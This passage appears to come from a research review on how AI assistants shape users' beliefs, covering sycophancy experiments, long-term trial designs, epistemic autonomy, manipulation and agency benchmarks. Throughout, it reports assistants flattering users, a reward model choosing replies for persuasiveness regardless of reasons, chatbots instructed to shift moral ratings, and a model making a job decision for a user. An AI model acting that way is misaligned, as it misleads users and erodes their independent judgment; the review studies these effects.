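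The evidence that satisfaction levels off is weaker than the evidence that it rises. Naveed and Fain's discussions had only about 50 people per version, so they could easily have missed a quarter-point difference. The default version's satisfaction also averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a more flattering version to score higher.

The task probably matters too, since people may want more comfort after a quarrel than when estimating a tax bill. That would explain why the preference for affirmation is easiest to find in studies of relationships. It doesn't explain the ratings in the policy discussions, where people had little at stake and still rated the accuracy-first version lower.

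Those participants may have been reacting to an unfamiliar style, since half of them used chatbots every day and were presumably accustomed to the default one. An assistant that challenges people without warning could seem broken or rude for the first ten minutes but useful later, and people could also tire of flattery over time. Single-session experiments can't measure these changes. As a first test of whether unfamiliarity affected the ratings, researchers could check whether daily users penalise the accuracy-first version more than people who rarely use chatbots do.

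Tone is the most serious complication. Naveed and Fain told the accuracy-first version to be respectful, but also to be brief, "skip unnecessary praise and filler" and point out flaws nobody had asked about. They told the sycophantic versions to be warm. People may therefore have disliked the bluntness rather than the disagreement, as the researchers acknowledge.

Users can also take a pleasant manner as a sign of accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Rewarding a friendly manner may also make models less accurate, since the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports that models retrained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed more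 often with false beliefs.

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies tone and agreement independently. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that either corrects their mistakes or agrees with them, in either a warm or a blunt tone. The conversations would cover questions with known answers, such as whether a tenant can withhold rent over a broken boiler. Participants would state how likely they think each answer is to be correct before and after the conversation, then rate the assistant. If they rate warm correction as highly as warm agreement, the low ratings of frank assistants are mostly due to tone, which developers can change without giving up accuracy. If they still prefer agreement, ratings will favour the assistant that leaves people worse informed, even when the other corrects them politely.

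## Following users over weeks and months

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's beliefs within an hour of a conversation. People use assistants for years, though, and their long-term effects raise several separate questions. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about her pension every few weeks. A month later she may have forgotten what it told her about tax. Its answers may build up into a good understanding of the scheme or into a lasting mistake. She may get better or worse at reading a pension statement on her own, and she may stop ringing the pension provider. Researchers need a different design to study each of these:

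| Question | Design | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does one conversation's effect last? | Delayed follow-up | Beliefs days or months later, with and without the conversation |
| Do repeated conversations add up? | Assigned daily use | Changes over time in people told to use the assistant and people told to do something else |
| Does unaided skill grow or shrink? | Unaided tests | Answers to new questions, without the assistant, after practice with it or without it |
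| Do people change where they seek information? | Random encouragement, or a panel of natural use | The sources people turn to when they are free to choose |

To study the effects of using an assistant for half a year, researchers can give a random half of participants a reason to use it, such as a free subscription, or pay them a little to avoid it, and then compare the two halves. They use incentives because they can't order people to use or avoid an assistant for that long.

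In a panel of natural use, researchers leave people's habits alone and question the same people every month or so. A panel records what people do in ordinary life, but it is weak evidence about causes. Someone with a new diagnosis will probably use an assistant more and also learn more about the disease, even if all the learning comes from their doctor. Comparing each person with themselves in earlier months removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as education, but not of things that change, such as the diagnosis.

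### Before and after an election

The effects of a single conversation sometimes last. Belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after people discussed them with a chatbot, but BallotBot's users lost their advantage over readers of the voter guide within a week.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election and 4,385 of them again the week after. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. In the treatment group, the chatbot or article rebutted false rumours about non-citizens voting or about errors in the voter rolls. In the control group, it covered other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

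The rebuttals reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reduction was still 0.20 points after the election (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.35). They also reduced belief in rumours that a participant's chatbot or article hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. These effects lasted but were small compared with the average starting agreement of about 4.7.

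The researchers also asked how confident people were in the accuracy of the national vote count. The rebuttals raised this confidence by 0.16 points before the election. Afterwards the difference was 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. Forgetting may not explain the drop, because Donald Trump had won in the meantime, and Republicans' confidence had shifted by several times the effect of the rebuttals. The comparison is still fair because both groups learned the result, but such big news can hide the effect of an earlier conversation.

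The correct answer to a question can change during a study. A man who learns from an assistant in March that his bank pays 4% on savings will be wrong in June if the bank has cut the rate. Researchers can avoid confusing this with bad advice by putting a date in the question, or by scoring each answer against the truth on the day they ask. They should include some facts that won't change. They should also count outdated beliefs separately, because someone who thinks they already know the rate may not check it again.

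### People who leave before the end

Linegar and colleagues lost 19% of their participants between the two election surveys. Dropout on this scale can make a useless assistant look helpful. Suppose two groups of 500 tenants both average 60 out of 100 on a quiz about their rights. One group then uses an assistant that teaches them nothing. If 100 people who average 40 leave that group, the remaining 400 have 30,000 − 4,000 = 26,000 points between them, an average of 65, so the assistant seems to have raised scores by five points.

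Equal dropout in both groups doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If 100 people who average 80 leave the other group, its average falls to 55 and the false gain doubles to ten points.

Testing everyone at the start would show that the people who left the assistant group had low scores. But people may also leave because of a later event, such as a bad experience with the assistant, so researchers can calculate best and worst cases for the assistant's effect. Suppose 400 tenants remain in the assistant group, with an average score of 65, and all 500 remain in the other group. Researchers remove a fifth of the larger group to make the sizes equal. If the lowest-scoring fifth average 40, removing them leaves an average of 65, and the effect is zero. If the highest-scoring fifth average 80, removing them leaves an average of 55, and the effect is ten points. For tenants who would have stayed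 in either group, the true effect lies between these limits, provided that the assistant made some people leave and didn't persuade anyone to stay.

In the election study, the fall in rumour belief held up under several checks for missing participants. Preventing dropout is better still, for example by paying people to answer every survey even if they stop using the assistant.

### Giving a verdict or guiding the user

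An assistant can tell people whether a claim is true or help them check it themselves. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether either approach still helps after people stop using the assistant. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group received a verdict with supporting evidence. Another chose among ways of checking the claim, such as investigating its source or finding professional fact-checks, and gave their own view after each step. The third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people to check claims on their own, using any websites or tools they liked.

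Ten days later, participants judged claims without any tools. The table gives the share they got right:

| | Straight after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided checking | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search (recruited later) | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |

People who had used the assistant kept about a third of their original advantage over the news group on claims they had already seen. They had no detectable advantage on new claims, so there is no sign that they had learned to judge claims better. However, the results are imprecise, and a rough calculation shows they are compatible with a real benefit of about five percentage points from guided checking and seven from the verdicts.

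The two versions of the assistant were also more alike than their descriptions suggest. The guided version passed on fact-checkers' ratings and offered its own conclusions. In one published conversation, about whether the language app Duolingo had apologised for a lesson that called J.K. Rowling mean, it told the participant that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated the claim true. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would learn from an assistant that withheld the answer.

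The success of people who searched for themselves, which Churina and colleagues emphasise, is the least secure of their results. These participants joined separately, so random assignment didn't make them comparable with the others. Only 45.8% of them returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. When the researchers removed enough of the group's top scorers to allow for this, its average fell to between 63% and 67%, and its lead over the other groups could be due to chance. It is also hard to see how one session of typically about 14 minutes could help people so much with unfamiliar claims they couldn't look up.

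### Four weeks of help with fake news

One session may be too little to build a skill. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, gave people three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone.

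The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. The researchers conclude that AI help "may ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation.

The study's own data are less alarming. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot that day. These judgments are a better test of lasting skill, because people aren't tired and haven't just been relying on help. Accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, with an interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This is only weak evidence of decline and no evidence of improvement.

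The study also had no control group that did the same tasks without AI, so the decline may have happened simply because people became bored with judging pictures. The analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, after 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks.

Rani and colleagues found that people did better on fake items when working alone after chats in which the AI had asked guiding questions. But the study examined many features of the conversations and didn't assign any of them at random. In the Althea experiment, which did assign guidance at random, guidance gave people no advantage on new claims.

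Participants' own impressions of what they have learned are less reliable than an unaided test. Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical of the AI at first but gradually came to trust it. By the end, some of them said it had taught them to spot false information, although the group as a whole showed no such gain.

### An unaided test a week after studying

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that students who learned about a new subject with AI knew more about it a week later than students who learned without it. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A random half could use any AI tool, and the others could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a test without help.

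Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, on a new unaided test, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Nearly 97% of the students came back, so dropout can't explain much of this lead. The AI group's second essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

Part of the first gain may come from cheating rather than learning, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain. The experiment also fixed how long students could study. Outside a laboratory, many would use AI to finish sooner, and they might learn less.

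This result is consistent with the findings on misinformation, because the students' test covered the subject they had studied. An assistant can teach someone about carbon capture without making them better at judging an unfamiliar claim. Much also depends on whether people use AI to explain the work or to do it. Across 22 estimates from 13 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, learning improved by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. But high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an unaided exam.

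In one experiment, about half of the students who used AI had it explain things, and about a third had it do the work. After a week, test scores had held up better among the students who asked for explanations. But students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the difference in scores could be due to chance.

### People who don't do what the study asks

About a third of the students allowed to use AI didn't use it. The 6.7-point gain is therefore the average effect of allowing students to use AI, whether or not they did. Permission raised use by 67.3 percentage points. If permission helped only by getting students to use AI, the average gain among students who used it because it was allowed was about ten points (6.7 / 0.673).

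Researchers can divide the difference in outcomes between the assigned groups by the difference in how much the groups used the assistant. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, which would be lost by directly comparing users with non-users.

The same calculation works when people in the control group use AI anyway. Supervisors watched the students for an hour, but nobody can watch people for six months to keep them from using it. Suppose 80% of a group encouraged to use an assistant does so, as does 40% of a group paid to avoid it. If the encouraged group scores two points higher, the effect of use is 2 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 5 points.

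This figure applies only to people whose assistant use the encouragement changed. People who would use an assistant with or without encouragement, and people who would never use one, may respond differently. The calculation also fails if the encouragement affects beliefs other than through assistant use, for instance if the weekly reminder to use the assistant also prompts people to read the news.

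### What the month-long trials measured

Several trials have followed people through weeks of repeated conversations, but they measured feelings, relationships and preferences instead of accuracy.

A 28-day trial run with OpenAI enrolled the most participants. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study whom people want to confide in. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Over the month, the share who said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the group that discussed personal matters and 9.5 in the group that could discuss anything,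 but didn't rise in the group that discussed impersonal matters.

This is some evidence that using an assistant changes where people would turn for help, but the trial recorded what people said they preferred, not whom they talked to. It also had no group without AI, and the analysis covered only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled. The researchers had planned to exclude people who missed too many daily tasks, but doing so after random assignment can make the groups differ. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group had preferred AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

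Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a group without AI. For 21 days, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to see it that way.

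*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to sycophancy, which lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions, or to have no AI conversations. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

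The sycophantic AI didn't make people detectably more certain of their views, or less humble about what they knew, than the neutral one did. Nor did it make them rate themselves further above average, as a single political chat had done in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments mainly compared flattery with disagreement, which may explain the difference. There was little sign that the effects built up over time. People's greater inclination to ask the AI for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken every session, only the feeling of being understood by the AI grew. None of the problems had an established right answer, so the trial couldn't measure whether anyone's judgment became less accurate.

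Ibrahim and colleagues used the same dated version of GPT-4o throughout, which protected the trial from updates. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, so a trial of the public product that month would have measured a mixture of two assistants. But a fixed version can be out of date by the time a long trial ends. Researchers who want to study the public product can record which version each person used and enroll people in monthly batches. An update will then reach some people in their first month and others in their fifth, which helps separate its effect from that of longer use.

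Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a UK AI Security Institute trial, led by Luettgau, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but saw no improvement in their well-being. The fact that people followed the advice isn't evidence that it was correct. For example, someone may act on a mistaken account of their employment rights and feel neither better nor worse.

Conversations with chatbots can also have a lasting effect on people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. About two weeks later, it was 6.8 among the 47 people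 who returned. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would also move ratings in those directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem. The ratings were also value judgments, which have no ground truth.

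### A six-month trial

The main question is whether months of ordinary use make people's beliefs more or less accurate than they would otherwise have been. The trials described here were too short to show this, since the longest lasted four weeks. They also don't show whether mild sycophancy slowly makes people overconfident, whether people who stop checking things for themselves lose the ability to do so, or whether people actually abandon other sources.

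A six-month trial could address all of these by randomly assigning participants to three groups. The first would receive free access to an ordinary assistant and regular encouragement to use it for questions about health, money and the law. The second would receive the same encouragement and the same model, adjusted to correct users' mistakes more readily. The third would receive small payments for using other sources. The model would stay fixed throughout.

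At the start and after one, three and six months, participants would give their credences in about 40 true and false claims on these subjects, some repeated and some new. The researchers would score the credences with the Brier score and report calibration separately. A random quarter of each group would answer only the first and last surveys, to show whether the extra surveys had affected what people learned.

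To test their unaided skill, everyone would check new claims, such as whether a letter about an unpaid tax bill is genuine, using the web but no AI. At the end, all three groups would go without an assistant for two weeks and then take a similar test, to see whether any lost skill returns. With participants' permission, software would record which kinds of source they used, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on participants' stated preferences.

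Such trials may be rare because they need so many people. As calculated earlier, detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 555 people per group if everyone does as asked. If 80% of the encouraged group and 40% of the discouraged group use an assistant, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.4 times that effect. The trial then needs 555 / 0.4², or about 3,470 people per group, and about 4,340 if a fifth of them will drop out.

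Comparing the two versions of the assistant requires far fewer people. If 80% of the people in each group use the version they receive, detecting an effect of the same size requires about 870 people per group, or 1,080 with the same dropout. A developer could therefore test whether a less sycophantic assistant leaves its users better informed with about a quarter as many people per group as it would need to test whether assistants help at all.

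## Judging whether users still reason for themselves

Someone could get a perfect accuracy score in a six-month trial just by remembering everything the assistant told them. Suppose two men both know they shouldn't drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Their Brier losses are the same, but one has learned that the juice raises the level of the drug in his blood, so he thinks to ask about his other tablets too. The other believes it only because an assistant told him, and would have believed the opposite just as readily.

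The second man may lack epistemic autonomy, which is the ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for oneself, including reasons for trusting a source. Researchers have to decide what autonomy requires before they can measure it.

### A patient who defers to her doctor

Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy surveys the main accounts of it. A useful case for comparing them is a patient who takes a statin because her reliable doctor told her it would reduce her risk of a heart attack. She hasn't read any of the research.

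On the strictest account, autonomy means independence. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes an ideal thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything". The patient clearly falls short of this ideal, and to meet it would have to master pharmacology and statistics before taking a tablet. But Fricker doesn't recommend the ideal, because she thinks anyone who tried to live by it would be paranoid, severely lacking in ability or deeply incoherent. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes such a person, the Maverick, who refuses all help and so knows little and keeps mistakes that friends could have corrected.

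Other accounts require a person to be responsive to reasons. Sanford Goldberg describes an autonomous person as someone who decides on the basis of reasons that she has, appreciates and could explain. Matheson and Lougheed take these to be direct reasons for the belief, and the patient has none. If the doctor's reliability also counts as a reason, she can meet the requirement, provided she would reconsider if her reasons changed, for instance if she learned that the doctor had been reading someone else's blood test.

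According to Thomas Scanlon, an autonomous person may rely on other people's judgment, but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and to weigh it against contrary evidence. The patient meets this standard if she can point to her doctor's training and record, and if she would report muscle pain instead of assuming that the doctor must be right. A patient who would trust anyone in a white coat does not meet it, even if her doctor is just as reliable and her belief just as true.

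Scanlon's account is the most useful one for judging assistants, because people usually consult them about things they can't work out alone. But it leaves out some of what people value in thinking for themselves. Some philosophers argue that nobody can acquire understanding just by being told. For example, the patient may know that the statin helps but be unable to work out what to do after missing a week of tablets. Many people also find it odd to take a moral belief on someone else's word, but not to take a botanist's word that a tree is an elm. The patient could therefore defer to the doctor about the size of the risk and still decide for herself whether reducing it is worth the side effects.

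A person's choice of questions matters too. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, counts choosing suitable topics of inquiry as part of epistemic autonomy. An assistant that always suggests the next question could take over that choice even if it answered every question correctly.

Thinking for oneself can also benefit other people. The philosopher Dellsén argues that it makes expert consensus more reliable, which helps everyone who depends on that consensus. Suppose five doctors each diagnose correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat the diagnosis of one assistant that is right 80% of the time, their unanimous verdict will also be right only 80% of the time. This gives doctors a reason to form their own opinions, but it doesn't give patients one, because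 other people don't rely on patients for diagnoses.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Someone who persuades by reasons offers considerations and leaves the other person to judge them. Manipulation is usually neither this nor coercion, but philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main proposals, and each has trouble with some clear cases:

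| What makes influence manipulative | How a doctor might do it | A case it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | Quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate, so that the patient agrees to surgery without noticing the effect of the wording | Nagging, which its target can hardly miss |
| It tricks someone into a faulty belief or emotion | Exaggerating a danger to cause more fear than the facts justify | Peer pressure that involves no falsehood |
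| It applies pressure, short of force | Making clear that refusing the drug will upset the doctor | Misdirection, which needs no pressure |

Moti Gorin defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it works through the target's own reasoning. This suggests asking whether an assistant would have argued the same way if the evidence had pointed in the other direction.

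Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, and Marchal and colleagues note that some scholars deny that AI systems have communicative intentions as people do. Michael Klenk's definition is easier to apply. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments selected replies for their persuasiveness, whether or not the reasons were good. By Klenk's definition, the developer of such a system could be manipulating people even if every sentence in the replies were true.

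Manipulation can also leave people better informed or better off. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but an honest way of helping would have been better. If an assistant did the same by manipulating her out of a false belief that the partner had changed, the belief gain would be positive, and measuring it would not detect the manipulation.

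To test whether users' beliefs track reasons, researchers could randomly assign people to see strong or weak arguments for the same claim. If the weak arguments change people's minds just as much, the assistant's influence doesn't depend on the quality of its reasons. To test for hidden influence, researchers could tell users afterwards how the assistant chose what to say, then ask whether they still hold the belief. For example, a patient may still want an operation after learning that her doctor quoted only the survival rate. The second test is less reliable because the disclosure could itself change people's minds for bad reasons, as warnings about political bias did.

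### Accuracy with help and without it

The assistant that makes users most accurate while they use it sometimes leaves them less accurate on their own than another assistant would. Suppose one assistant tells users whether a suspicious message is a scam, and they are right 90% of the time with it and 60% without it. Another guides them through checking the message themselves, and they are right 80% of the time with it and 75% without it.

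If users are without help for a share u of the messages they judge, their overall accuracy is 90 − 30u per cent with the first assistant and 80 − 5u per cent with the second:

| Share of messages judged without help | Assistant that gives a verdict | Assistant that guides checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 79.5% |
| 40% | 78% | 78% |
| 70% | 69% | 76.5% |

The verdict is better for people who are without help less than 40% of the time, and guidance is better for everyone else. The threshold falls to 25% if a mistake made without help does twice as much harm, perhaps because scammers rush people on the phone.

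A user is "without help" when the assistant is unavailable, such as when a battery is flat, but also when the assistant is open and the user doesn't think to ask about a message that looks ordinary. Estimating u therefore means recording the decisions people make in daily life, including those they make without consulting the assistant.

These figures don't show whether either assistant harmed users' skill. If similar people who had used neither assistant were right 70% of the time, the verdicts would have made users worse at judging messages alone, but if that figure were 55%, users would have learned something even from the verdicts. The conflict may be milder in practice, since Churina and colleagues found no detectable difference in unaided accuracy between people who had received verdicts and those who had received guidance.

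### Scoring an assistant's replies

Following users for months is expensive, so researchers have built automated tests that score how an assistant behaves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. They chose six behaviours that they thought would support it. For each one, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automated quality checks and a sorting method that favours variety to select 500. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies. The table gives the average score across 25 models:

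| Behaviour | What the simulated user sends | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A question with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | A choice between an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | A dense paragraph containing one false claim | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | A request to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
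| Encouraging learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | A request that the model act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In one example, a student wants to work out why a statistic falls as they add variables to a model, and asks for help without being told the reason. A reply loses seven points for stating the answer and four for asking no guiding questions. One reply that stated the answer, asked no guiding questions and had two other faults scored zero. Another that suggested a small experiment and asked questions scored ten.

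No developer's models did well on everything. Anthropic's were the most supportive overall but had the worst average score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All these models are now old, so the scores are more useful for showing how much behaviour can vary than for choosing an assistant.

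Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the automated grader, o3, had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human grade, compared with 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. o3 therefore matched people's shared judgment better than a typical person did, but people often disagreed about what supports agency.

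The accounts of autonomy suggest some reasons for that disagreement. If a user wants to choose a job because the company's name is a palindrome, an honest reminder about the salary could count as steering them away from their values or as persuading them with reasons. A model loses points for making an important decision for the user, but on Scanlon's account a user who has good grounds for trusting a recommendation can follow it and remain autonomous. The low scores for encouraging learning are easier to interpret, because those users had explicitly asked not to be given the answer.

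Each of these tests has one message and one reply, so they can't show what happens when a user insists. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. They turned 26 sets of criteria, some from existing tests and some from outside experts, into 809 yes-or-no measures, 460 of whether a model does something helpful and 349 of whether it avoids something harmful. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenage and adult users and tried to draw out failures, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

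Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models did the helpful thing 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful thing 53.1% of the time. They did worst on three sets of measures closely related to autonomy:

| What the measures cover | Helpful behaviour present | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving users in charge of their own plans | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Giving information that lets users decide for themselves | 47.1% | 25.6% |
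| Helping users think instead of doing the thinking for them | 51.9% | 22.9% |

In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but stagnant job against an offer in another city. The model began by offering a framework for comparing them and asking about money and career growth. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged the change, it said its answer had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model at one point made the choice for the user, even though it supported the user's own reasoning before and after.

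The 0.0% result needs particular caution. All ten models failed those seven measures in all 420 conversations, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the criteria and judgments need an audit before anyone blames the models. A measure that every model always fails can't help anyone choose between them. Support for the other scores is also incomplete. The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, but those cases covered only four measures. The experts agreed with one another least on whether a model had helped someone learn step by step. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, so it graded its own conversations.

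Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the percentages don't estimate how often these failures occur in ordinary use. More importantly, both benchmarks score the assistants' replies, not the users' reasoning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on support for agency without its users becoming more autonomous. A real person told to turn down the job might ask why, find the reason weak and accept the offer. Another might receive a balanced list of questions and ignore it. Researchers could test whether the scores predict how well users reason alone by randomly assigning people to high- and low-scoring assistants and later testing them without one.

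### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did measure people in *DeliberationBench*. They wanted a standard for good influence on political views that didn't require agreement about which views are right, so they used deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly sampled citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again.

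The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. They had 4,088 other Americans each talk to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed proposals from the polls, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll.

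Proposals that gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. This was true for questions about both American policy and how chatbots should behave, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. People who talked about travel did not show this pattern. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than most of the others.

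On the American policy questions, deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the AI conversations didn't detectably change it. Views became slightly more spread out after people talked to AI, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

The main weakness is the assumption that people change their minds in deliberative polls for good reasons. Participants may be swayed by the organisers' choice of experts and briefings, or defer to a confident neighbour. An assistant might also know something that the organisers left out, in which case disagreeing with the poll would be a good sign. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers excluded subjects such as immigration.

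Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural, but the test compares people's final views without checking how they reached them. Suppose everyone in a poll moves from 5 to 5.5 after hearing both sides. A chatbot that uses flattery to move half its users from 5 to 7 and the other half from 5 to 4 produces the same average change. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that models could move people in the right direction through faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests and warn developers against training models to match it. They also reject the simpler goal of making AI less persuasive, because that could reward a model for stopping people from changing their minds when they want to.

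### Warranted trust and dependence

All these tests are based on the assumption that relying on an assistant can be a problem. One objection is that deferring to a reliable source is itself good reasoning. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that people have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that others have good reasons to believe it. Because an expert knows more than a layperson, it is sometimes rational for the layperson to refuse to think for themselves. For example, if users spot 60% of scams alone and 90% with an assistant, they would usually be foolish to overrule it.

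Hardwig's argument supports deference only when people have good grounds for it, and it does not settle what they should do with their own evidence. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) contrasts two answers: the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons, or the user should add the output to those reasons. Lange prefers the second.

Suppose an assistant that is right 90% of the time tells a man that a drug is safe for him. He remembers a bad reaction to a similar drug. Such memories are six times as common among people for whom this drug is unsafe as among people for whom it is safe. If he relies only on the assistant's answer, he should be 90% confident that the drug is safe. If he combines the answer with his own evidence, the odds that it is safe fall from 9:1 to 9:6, a probability of 60%, and he should ring a pharmacist. This assumes that the assistant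 didn't know about the reaction. If it had already taken the reaction into account, he would be counting the same evidence twice by lowering his confidence again.

A doctor would probably have asked about past reactions and might have hesitated before answering. Lange argues that uncritical deference is more dangerous with AI because its workings are opaque, its authority reinforces itself and it gives no clear sign when it fails. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. People learn from experience how far to trust the machine, but a chatbot's humanlike language seems to encourage them to rely on what it writes without checking the facts. They also learn within hours whether the washing machine's prediction was right, while someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may not find out for 20 years whether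 the answer was right.

To separate warranted trust from dependence, researchers can see whether people's reliance changes when the reasons for it change:

| What researchers do | Sign of warranted trust | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about subjects on which the assistant is more or less reliable | Users check more answers on its weak subjects | Users accept answers equally often on all subjects |
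| Show users good evidence against an answer | Their confidence falls, or they look further | Their confidence doesn't change |
| Ask users why they trust the assistant | They mention its past accuracy or sources they have checked | They mention only its fluency or confident tone |
| Take the assistant away | They find another good source | They guess or give up |

People's behaviour is better evidence than their explanations, because someone may have learned when to be careful without being able to say how. The tests should use questions on which a mistake would be serious enough to justify checking, since it is reasonable to accept an unchecked answer about something like a film's running time.

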